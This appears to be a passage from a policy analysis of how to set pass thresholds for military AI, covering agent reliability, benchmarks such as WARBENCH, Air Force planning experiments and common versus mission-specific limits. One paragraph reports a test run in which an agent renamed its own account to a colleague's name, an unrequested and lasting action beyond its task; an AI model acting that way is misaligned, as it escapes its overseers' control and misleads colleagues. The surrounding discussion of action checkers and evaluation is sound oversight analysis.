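| Step success falls steadily from 99% to 95% as the mission goes on | 54% |
| The agent repairs half of its errors before the next step | 90% |
| Errors cluster: 99.9% step success in nine missions out of ten, 90.9% in the tenth | 90% |

Failed runs suggest that testers should not count on agents to repair their own errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents on civilian tasks. The typical fault entered 18 percent of the way through a run, and its effect became visible after a further 67 percent. In a 20-step mission, such a fault would enter at about step 4 and show up about 13 steps later.

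In 72 percent of the failed runs, the agents had already received evidence against the error, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot be used to estimate how often agents recover and succeed. The results suggest that a separate checker reading the same evidence could catch many errors.

Testing whole missions is the safest course, but it is expensive. If an agent's true success rate is 95 percent, testers would need to run nearly 200 missions to have an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is above 90 percent. Scores for individual steps are still useful for finding where failures begin.

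### A bounded mission and a graded path

Richard and colleagues conclude that public test methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable", but might support narrower claims as they mature. They would start with a mission envelope, a written statement of the role and conditions in which people may trust the agent. For the ship-tracking agent, the envelope might specify one task group, four sensor feeds and an officer who checks each new entry. Testers could then derive a threshold from the harm that a missing or false entry would cause in that role.

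The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose developers state the roads, speeds and weather that a car can handle. War is harder to describe in advance, as Richard and colleagues acknowledge, and an enemy will try to push the agent outside its envelope. Software can enforce some of the limits by checking each action before the agent carries it out, much as the safety trip on the X-62A fighter monitors preset limits. If an agent is permitted to query four sensor feeds, a checker can reliably block a query to a fifth, but it would have trouble recognising a misleading summary of the four.

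Testers also need to grade the agent's whole sequence of actions. In one released test run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some software was located. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A test that checked only whether the software was running would record one failure but not the renamed account, and restarting the agent would not restore the account's original name.

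Grading an agent's steps as well as its final answer can change whether it passes a test. If an agent gives a good final answer in 92 of 100 test missions but reads a forbidden database in 9 of those 92, only 83 missions were acceptable. The agent meets a 90 percent threshold if only its answers are graded, but misses it if its steps are graded too.

People take a long time to read such sequences, so developers often have another language model grade them. Richard and colleagues report that no model judge did well on every type of task in the first benchmark with expert labels. The judges' verdicts also changed when researchers reworded the grading instructions without changing their meaning. Richard and colleagues recommend using model judges for exploration and sorting cases, but not for certification.

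### Repeated runs and expiry dates

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in consistency. Suppose agent A succeeds 80 percent of the time in each of ten scenarios, while agent B always succeeds in eight of them and always fails in the other two. If testers run each scenario once, both will score about 8 out of 10. Repeating each scenario 20 times would reveal the difference. Agent B is probably the better choice if its mission envelope can exclude the two scenarios it fails, because its failures are predictable.

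Repeated runs also show whether an apparent improvement is real. Richard and colleagues cite a review of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. In seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs. A programme that picked the design with the best single score could easily pick one that did well by chance.

Even a thorough test measures the agent only as it was at the time. Richard and colleagues therefore propose that approval should have a named owner and defined expiry conditions. Approval could end when the agent is given a new model or tool, or when its behaviour changes markedly. To detect changes caused by the agent's memory, testers could keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, run the same sample of live inputs through the copy and the agent in use, and compare the results.

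The primary unresolved issue, according to the study, is how large a change should end the approval. Small changes take a long time to detect. If an agent's mission success rate fell from 90 to 80 percent, testers would need about 70 graded missions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. A headquarters that grades two missions a day would need five weeks, longer than the Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying a new model.

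### Language models on military tasks

Researchers have begun to test language models on military work, and the results depend heavily on the task. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the first stage of planning, in which a staff works out what its orders require. The researchers gave 20 models ten fictional crises, each with 10 to 12 documents, and asked for a brief of up to 3,000 words. A language model then graded the briefs against 1,257 requirements written by experts.

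The best model met 62 percent of the requirements. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, briefs included 58 percent of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33 percent of those that the reader had to infer. At least six in ten failures were omissions, which a check for false statements would miss.

It is hard to say whether 62 percent is good enough, because no human planners wrote briefs for comparison and four experts who graded the same items often disagreed. The weighted score also lets good points cancel serious mistakes. The briefs contained about two critically harmful errors each. Each of these errors subtracts 9 points, while an important correct point adds 5, so two important correct points more than offset one error. A force that wanted to set a pass mark on the benchmark would therefore need a separate limit on critically harmful errors.

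Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested nine models on 136 scenarios from real wars since 1945, with names and places removed. Three language models scored the quality of each decision from 0 to 1, and also checked whether it complied with the law of armed conflict, using criteria written by military lawyers. The table shows one model of each type:

| Model | Open or desert terrain | Urban terrain | Legal compliance |
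|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (large, open) | 0.85 | 0.64 | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (small, runs on a laptop) | 0.33 | 0.11 | 31% |

Claude's average score, weighted by the number of scenarios in each terrain, is 0.84. It would therefore pass a common threshold of 0.82 for every use, including in cities, where it scored 0.80. Small differences in scores may be unreliable, because all three judges were also among the nine models tested and only 18 scenarios had open terrain. Li and colleagues tested the models in January and February 2026, so the scores also predate the current leading models.

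Compressing a model to run on a small computer can also change its test results. Llama's legal compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 percent when the researchers stored each of its coefficients in 4 bits instead of 16. A unit that tested the full version on a server would know little about how the compressed version would behave in a vehicle.

Other benchmarks cover rules and doctrine. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) gave 21 commercial models 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics rules, and found critical gaps. *SALUTE* (2026) tests knowledge of military doctrine and news. A model adapted for defence beat the two general versions of Qwen3-8B on all eight SALUTE tasks, so a general model's score may not apply to its military version. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested the targeting decisions of three public models in simulated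 conflicts, but states that it cannot predict how adapted military systems would behave.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has compared AI planning tools with people in a series of experiments called DASH. The service's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The service said the tools were about as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 percent. If 70 percent of 6,000 solutions are valid, staff must weed out the other 1,800. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* quotes a more measured assessment from Major General Robert Claude, who said that not all the plans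 were viable.

Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that in the third experiment, in September 2025, 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human teams' plans. People took about 19 minutes, while the tools took less than one. Observers saw no hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models hallucinated on 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. The tools in the Air Force test worked from a supplied set of facts, which may explain much of the difference.

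The experiment's conditions favoured the best tool in some ways. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains that the Air Force deliberately gave its people unfamiliar problems under time pressure, and that the company behind the tool had reformatted all the data beforehand. But the problems were also new to the tools, and planners in real wars also face unfamiliar problems under pressure. The experiment is good evidence that AI can help with this task, though the officer in charge said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

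Generating options is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning. If each step succeeded 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole process would succeed 67 percent of the time (0.97¹³). People checking the work between steps could raise that figure considerably.

### A threshold without a single mission

Both kinds of threshold are hard to set for a general-purpose model. A common threshold needs a test that represents the model's uses, and a score on doctrine questions or historical battles is little evidence of whether an agent will keep a ship list accurate. The developer also has not chosen a mission on which to base a mission-specific threshold.

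Once a staff has chosen a use, it can derive a threshold. Suppose an agent drafts surveillance plans in 20 steps and an officer reviews them. The officer approves every sound plan and catches 80 percent of the bad ones, and the staff wants at least 98 percent of approved plans to be sound. If m is the share of the agent's plans that are sound, then

m / (m + 0.20 × (1 − m)) ≥ 0.98

which gives m ≥ 0.907, or about 91 percent. If a busy officer catches only 20 percent of the bad plans, the agent needs about 97.5 percent. With independent steps, the required success rate per step rises from 99.5 to almost 99.9 percent. The same model could therefore be good enough for one headquarters and not for another with a heavier workload.

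Testing every use this way would be a huge task. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI service, has had 1 million users and nearly 40 million prompts, according to CDAO. The official who spoke to Defense One welcomed the chance for people to build their own agents. Testers could reasonably start with the agents that propose targets or move forces, and limit the rest to tasks whose errors are easy to notice and undo. Even that would require a record of which agents exist and what they can do. The same official expected that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

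## The arguments for common and for mission-specific thresholds

Two headquarters that use the same planning agent can sensibly set different thresholds for it. One might require 91 percent of its plans to be sound, while a busier one requires 97.5 percent. An outsider who hears only that both agents passed cannot tell which is better. Supporters of common thresholds see this as a serious defect, while supporters of mission-specific ones think different workloads call for different thresholds.

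### The nine cases compared

| Case | Measure | Who set the limit | Did it vary by mission? | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | Share of objects identified correctly | No published limit | Unknown, but scores varied widely by terrain | New terrain, or targets rarer than in the test |
| California aircraft detector | Conditions missing from the training images, and accuracy in the new region | The operator, in the researchers' proposal | Yes | A relevant condition left off the list |
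| GARD | Share of lost accuracy that a defence recovers | DARPA | No, within each phase | A stronger attack than testers tried |
| Project AMMO | Difference between recent and reference sonar data | Alarm value unpublished; commanders set the acceptable mine risk | The mine risk does | Lower recall with no visible change in the inputs |
| MIL-STD-882E | Severity and probability of accidents | A Pentagon committee | No, though a mission can change the severity | Conditions in service that the tests lacked |
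| Lavender (disputed) | Share of sampled names judged correct | Reportedly the army that used it | The cut-off reportedly moved with demand for targets | A lower cut-off or a wider definition of a militant |
| Manual 5000.101 | Recall, precision and measures that each programme chooses | Each programme | Yes | A measure that does not fit the mission |
| Section 1533 | Performance standards, not yet written | A Pentagon team | By risk of use | A risk level that covers very different uses |
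| AI agents | Success over whole missions, as researchers propose | No published limit | Yes, in the proposal | New memory or tools after the test |

Of the nine cases, only GARD and MIL-STD-882E had published numerical limits that applied across uses. GARD's limits were research targets, so missing one did not keep any weapon out of service. The limits in MIL-STD-882E affect fielding, but they determine who must accept a risk and do not forbid any system. None of the cases therefore shows what happens when a force applies a common performance threshold to military AI and rejects the systems that fall short.

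### Common metrics and common thresholds

In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025), of the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, support their case for a new readiness scale by citing a complaint that agencies "lack common metrics to assess trustworthiness". The complaint appears in *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter summary from the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an expert panel that Congress created.

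The commission wanted NIST to provide standards and performance metrics and refresh them regularly. But when it considered how good a system must be, it asked how much confidence is enough "in the given circumstance". It was therefore asking for common metrics with thresholds that could vary. For example, two programmes can measure recall at 300 metres by the same procedure even if one requires 91 percent and the other 98.

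### The case for common thresholds

A common threshold would make it easier to compare systems and reuse results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that standard tests would help the Pentagon screen out weak systems before deployment. Kapusta and colleagues write that safety, cybersecurity and ethics offices now review a system separately, so its developers may have to rerun tests or write several slightly different reports.

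Shared tests would provide most of these benefits without a shared pass mark, because each buyer could apply its own limit to the published results. A shared pass mark would add a quick way to reject bad models, which is safe if the mark is so low that no mission could use a model that fails. The tests are also scarce. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* finds that only about 2 percent of AI benchmarks relate to defence, and that most of those concern text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity.

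With common thresholds, developers would also know what to aim for. TechNet (2025), a lobby group for technology companies, asked NIST for a testing standard with a common language and practical guidance. It was commenting on a general standard, not a military one, but a small company selling one detector to six programmes would have the same interest in a single target. A contract can state a mission-specific target just as clearly if the programme sets it before companies bid, but the company would still have to spend money meeting six targets. With a single target, however, all six programmes might get a model that suits none of them well.

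The shortage of testers is a stronger argument for common thresholds. The Pentagon's test office reported that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against technologies such as AI (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*). For example, if it took 60 working days to work out a threshold for a system and 100 to run the tests, ten evaluators who each worked 200 days a year could assess 12 systems a year if each system needed its own threshold, or 20 if a common one already existed.

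Evaluators can also save time by sharing simulation tools. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends giving testers and contractors common, validated tools so that programmes do not each build their own. If shared tools cut the testing from 100 days to 60, the team could assess 16 systems a year and still set a threshold for each.

Allies might want to rely on each other's test results as well. CNAS (2024) describes talks in which experts from rival countries, including the United States and China, sought consensus on principles and practices for testing military AI. Agreeing on a pass mark is harder than agreeing on practices. Suppose one ally considers a wrongful strike 10 times as bad as a missed target and another considers it 50 times as bad. By the cost rule used for Maven, the first should act on a probability above 91 percent and the second on one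 above 98 percent. The second ally could make little use of a certificate based on the first's threshold, but both could use the underlying test results.

Connecting the allies' systems can also invalidate earlier test results. In a scenario by Richard and colleagues, a country joins a coalition's network of AI agents and brings its own rules of engagement and chain of authority. The network then no longer matches the set of connected systems that was tested.

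### Khlaaf and Myers West on weakened risk thresholds

The remaining argument for a common limit is that it can withstand pressure to field a system early. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, develop this argument from the history of nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the mathematical analysis of risk, held that in a democracy experts should only estimate a risk, and society should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life.

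Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that no comparable public decision exists for AI. Companies and AI safety organisations have instead set their own tolerances, which they justify by citing a race with China. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that familiar safety terms have lost their meaning as a result. A safety case, for instance, is a structured argument that a system meets a limit in a particular use. They criticise Google DeepMind for using safety cases to set the limit, because they think the limit should be set first.

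They illustrate a proper limit with safety integrity levels, an engineering scale for how often a protective function may fail when it is needed. The lowest level allows failure rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and the highest allows rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. If human review counted as such a function, an officer who missed one bad plan in five would not meet even the lowest level.

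Khlaaf and Myers West insist on assessing each military AI application individually, much as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design. They reject general benchmarks and a single performance score for all systems. They would set one limit on the risk to people, and the performance needed to stay within it would differ between systems.

Their worry about pressure is well founded. In 2003 the acceptable mine risk in an Iraqi waterway became whatever risk remained after 24 hours, and the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy lets officials waive test requirements. Their own evidence is mostly about changed terminology, hurried pilot projects and the use of poorly tested systems. A record of officials lowering a specific limit would make a stronger case.

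Their remedy would also be slow, since they accept that agreeing on risk thresholds can take years or decades. In the meantime, they want forces to keep using existing military standards. But MIL-STD-882E doesn't prohibit any system, so a determined department could still field a dangerous one.

Starr's model also fits war imperfectly. People who live near a nuclear plant can vote on its safety rules and use its electricity, while civilians near a military target usually have no vote in the country that attacks them. A legislature might choose a limit that protects its own troops well and foreign civilians badly. Khlaaf and Myers West do list "to whom safety is afforded" among the questions to settle, but public deliberation in one country may not settle it fairly.

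### The case for mission-specific thresholds

Browne and Bailey say that whether a 5 percent error rate is tolerable depends on whether the AI controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations. MITRE's *Future State of Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a set of slides prepared for the Pentagon's developmental testers, notes that statistical measures are useful but don't address how AI enables the mission. CNAS therefore wants programme offices to keep revising their metrics with testers and operators as the planned use of a system changes.

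A supporter of common thresholds could accept all this and set the common threshold for the hardest mission. Every system that passed would be good enough for every mission. But only the airfield in the earlier example needs a camera with 98 percent recall. The convoy would have to wait for one too, while drones kept hitting its trucks.

A single number also encourages developers to tune their models to the test. Turri and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which measured social connection by time on the site and interactions with posts. Its algorithm learned to show people posts that upset them, so the metrics could improve while social connection got worse. A detector's developer could similarly concentrate on the vehicles that appear most often in a common test.

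The usual defence is an independent test dataset, but it weakens with repeated use. Suppose the threshold is 85 percent recall and the dataset contains 100 vehicles. A detector with a true recall of 80 percent has about a one-in-eight chance of passing by luck. If a company submits five such detectors with unrelated errors, there is about an even chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.87⁵ = 0.50). Mission-specific tests have the same weakness, but a dataset used by the whole industry will receive many more submissions. Testers can limit the number of submissions or use new images each time.

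A uniform limit can also keep out a system that is better than what a force already has. The hypothetical convoy camera that stops 75 percent of drones fails its 80 percent requirement, even though tired lookouts stop only about half. Khlaaf and Myers West, however, reject human performance as a safety standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways.

Their objection has some force even when the AI has the better average. Suppose 20 drones attack each day, and an enemy finds a paint scheme that hides every drone from the camera on one day in four. The camera stops all 20 on the other days, so it still averages 75 percent, while ten drones get past the lookouts every day. A force that could survive ten hits in a day but not 20 might prefer the lookouts, or better still use both. This is a reason to measure how failures cluster as well as the average, but the present method's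 poor performance still matters, because crews are left with that method if the camera is rejected.

### Limits that commanders set for themselves

The obvious danger of mission-specific thresholds is that commanders will choose whatever limits let them proceed. If the Israeli officers' account of Lavender is right, the military lowered the cut-off just because it was short of targets.

Commanders have a claim to set the threshold because they know the conditions and answer for the results. A distant authority can also give way to pressure. If one commander accepts too much risk, one operation suffers, but if the Pentagon sets a common threshold too low, it affects every programme that relies on it.

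Dividing responsibility gives some protection. Richard and colleagues separate test and evaluation from the decision to field a system, which also depends on need, cost and schedule and typically belongs to an authority outside the test organisation. A commander could propose a threshold based on the needs of the mission, and someone outside the command could approve it before the test. Any later change would need a recorded reason.

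The Department of Defense already has a similar arrangement for its procedures. Under Manual 5000.101, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve exceptions for systems on that office's oversight list. Extending this to thresholds would help only the systems on the list, and most fast-track programmes are not on it. A commander in combat may also have only hours to decide. An emergency change that expired after three days unless an outside official renewed it would allow for that, and would at least prevent a temporary limit from becoming permanent unnoticed.

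### Readiness levels and assurance frameworks

Some proposals would replace a single threshold with a series of stages. The Pentagon already rates the maturity of technology on a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system proven in operation). Browne and Bailey point out that an AI model could reach level 7 (a prototype in an operational environment) and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

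Their AI Readiness Framework adds five criteria:

- alignment, meaning that the system's behaviour fits its commanders' goals and rules
- justified confidence, based on test evidence
- governance, such as oversight and control of model versions
- data readiness
- human readiness, including training and appropriate trust

A system must meet a minimum standard on each one, so excellent data cannot make up for untrained operators. But Browne and Bailey acknowledge that deciding how much alignment is enough is partly a value judgement, and they leave decision makers to judge whether the tested performance is acceptable for the mission.

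A similar idea for civilian uses is at an earlier stage. New Lines Institute (2026) suggests that a working group convened by NIST decide whether "Autonomy Readiness Levels" for safety-critical systems are warranted yet.

The assurance framework by Kapusta and colleagues standardises the process instead. Developers prepare a plan, gather evidence until the relevant people accept the case for the system, and maintain that case while the system is in service. They reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear. The process does not prescribe acceptable levels of performance or risk, but it requires developers to establish the criteria by which others express their confidence. Khlaaf and Myers West would presumably object to that requirement, because it gives the people who build a system influence over the standard it has to meet. An outside authority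 could set the acceptable levels and leave the rest of the process unchanged.

### Fixed floors for harm, separate limits for performance

An intermediate position is to use common metrics, test procedures and fixed limits on harm, but set the required level of task performance separately for each mission. Parts of this approach already exist. MIL-STD-882E ties its limits to severity, section 1533 calls for assessment levels based on the risk of each use, and Lawfare, a legal publication, describes the testing standards that Congress ordered for intelligence agencies as "risk-based".

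Suppose a force decides that systems whose errors can kill civilians may cause, on average, no more than one wrongful strike in 1,000 missions. Let N be the number of harmless objects that a detector examines in a mission, f its false-positive rate, and r the share of false alarms that human reviewers fail to reject. The floor then requires

N × f × r ≤ 0.001, or f ≤ 0.001 / (N × r)

If reviewers wrongly accept 1 false alarm in 100, the limits for two missions are:

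| | Cleared area of sea | City |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless objects examined | 20 | 20,000 |
| Highest permitted false-positive rate | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Harmless objects needed to verify it, with no false alarms | About 600 | About 600,000 |

The same limit on harm produces false-positive limits that differ by a factor of 1,000. A common threshold for harm therefore requires mission-specific thresholds for the detector. Recall is a separate choice. Finding 60 percent of boats may be enough for a routine patrol but far too little when one of them may carry missiles.

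The approach would save evaluators some time. Suppose they spend half of the 60 days for each threshold deciding how much harm is acceptable. If they made that decision just once for each of five severity classes, they could assess 14 systems in the first year and 15 in later years, compared with 12 under full tailoring and 20 under a common threshold.

### Gaps in the intermediate position

A programme that assigns its own system to a severity class has an incentive to choose a low one. The choice can depend on how the system is described. The Israeli military calls Lavender a database that assists analysts, while officers described it as a source of names for attack. The first description suggests a low class and the second suggests the highest. It would be safer to base the class on what people do with the output and to have an outside office assign it.

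Descriptions are even less reliable for AI agents. Richard and colleagues observe that an agent exercises whatever authority its tools allow, whether or not a commander explicitly granted it. If an agent is described as drafting reports but can also send orders to a unit, it belongs in the class for sending orders, unless software blocks that action.

Moving a system to a new mission can change both its class and its performance. NSCAI suggested exploring labels that name the narrow task developers designed and tested a system for, and it wanted retesting to be required when the setting changes. The assurance that Kapusta and colleagues describe also holds only within a defined scope. If approval lapsed automatically outside that scope, Maven's desert models would have needed a new test before use in the Philippines. But approvals would then lapse at the start of a war, when forces move and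 testers are busiest. A force could keep using the system to point analysts to places worth checking, but not to nominate targets for strikes until testers had results from the new theatre.

The change may also happen without anyone deciding it, as when analysts gradually start sending a search detector's output straight to a strike cell. A label would not stop them, so someone has to monitor how units use the output.

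A limit per mission also does not cap the total number of wrongful strikes. If every mission in a campaign of 13,000 just met the limit, the force should expect 13. Risk engineers distinguish individual risk, the yearly chance that a particular person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. A limit per mission controls neither directly. People in one heavily searched district could face a high individual risk even if every mission over it met the limit.

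Floors on wrongful strikes also leave out deaths from missed targets. A force could meet the city limit with a detector that flags almost nothing, but its troops would face the launchers the detector missed. A floor for misses would address that, but a detector might be unable to meet both floors at any decision threshold. The force would then have to compare the detector with its current method, which may fall even further short of both floors.

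### Disagreements about facts and about authority

Part of the dispute is about facts. If tailoring rarely changed a verdict, a common threshold would be the sensible choice because it takes less work. Testers could check this by judging 20 detectors for five missions each, first against a common threshold and then against one set for each mission, and counting how many of the 100 verdicts changed. If 2 did, the extra work would be hard to justify, while 30 would be strong evidence for tailoring. Researchers could also study how often officials waive fixed thresholds, and whether outside approval reduces errors or only adds paperwork.

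Such studies would not determine how many wrongful deaths are acceptable, or who should decide. NSCAI leaves it to "those charged with utilizing AI" to decide how much confidence is enough. Khlaaf and Myers West want civil society, legislatures and judicial bodies to decide how much risk is tolerable. Section 1533, as AGORA reproduces it, makes a team led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer responsible for the assessment levels. These groups could set different limits from the same test data.

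The two kinds of disagreement are easy to confuse. Two officials may argue about whether a system can achieve 98 percent precision in a city when they actually disagree about what to do if it cannot. One would go ahead at 90 percent because troops need the targets, and the other would withhold the system, so a more accurate estimate of precision would not resolve their disagreement.

The law also limits how far anyone can delegate the decision. A legislature can forbid detectors that fall below a certain standard, but a commander who orders a strike with an approved detector must still judge that particular attack. An outside authority can therefore set a minimum, but the commander may have to demand more.
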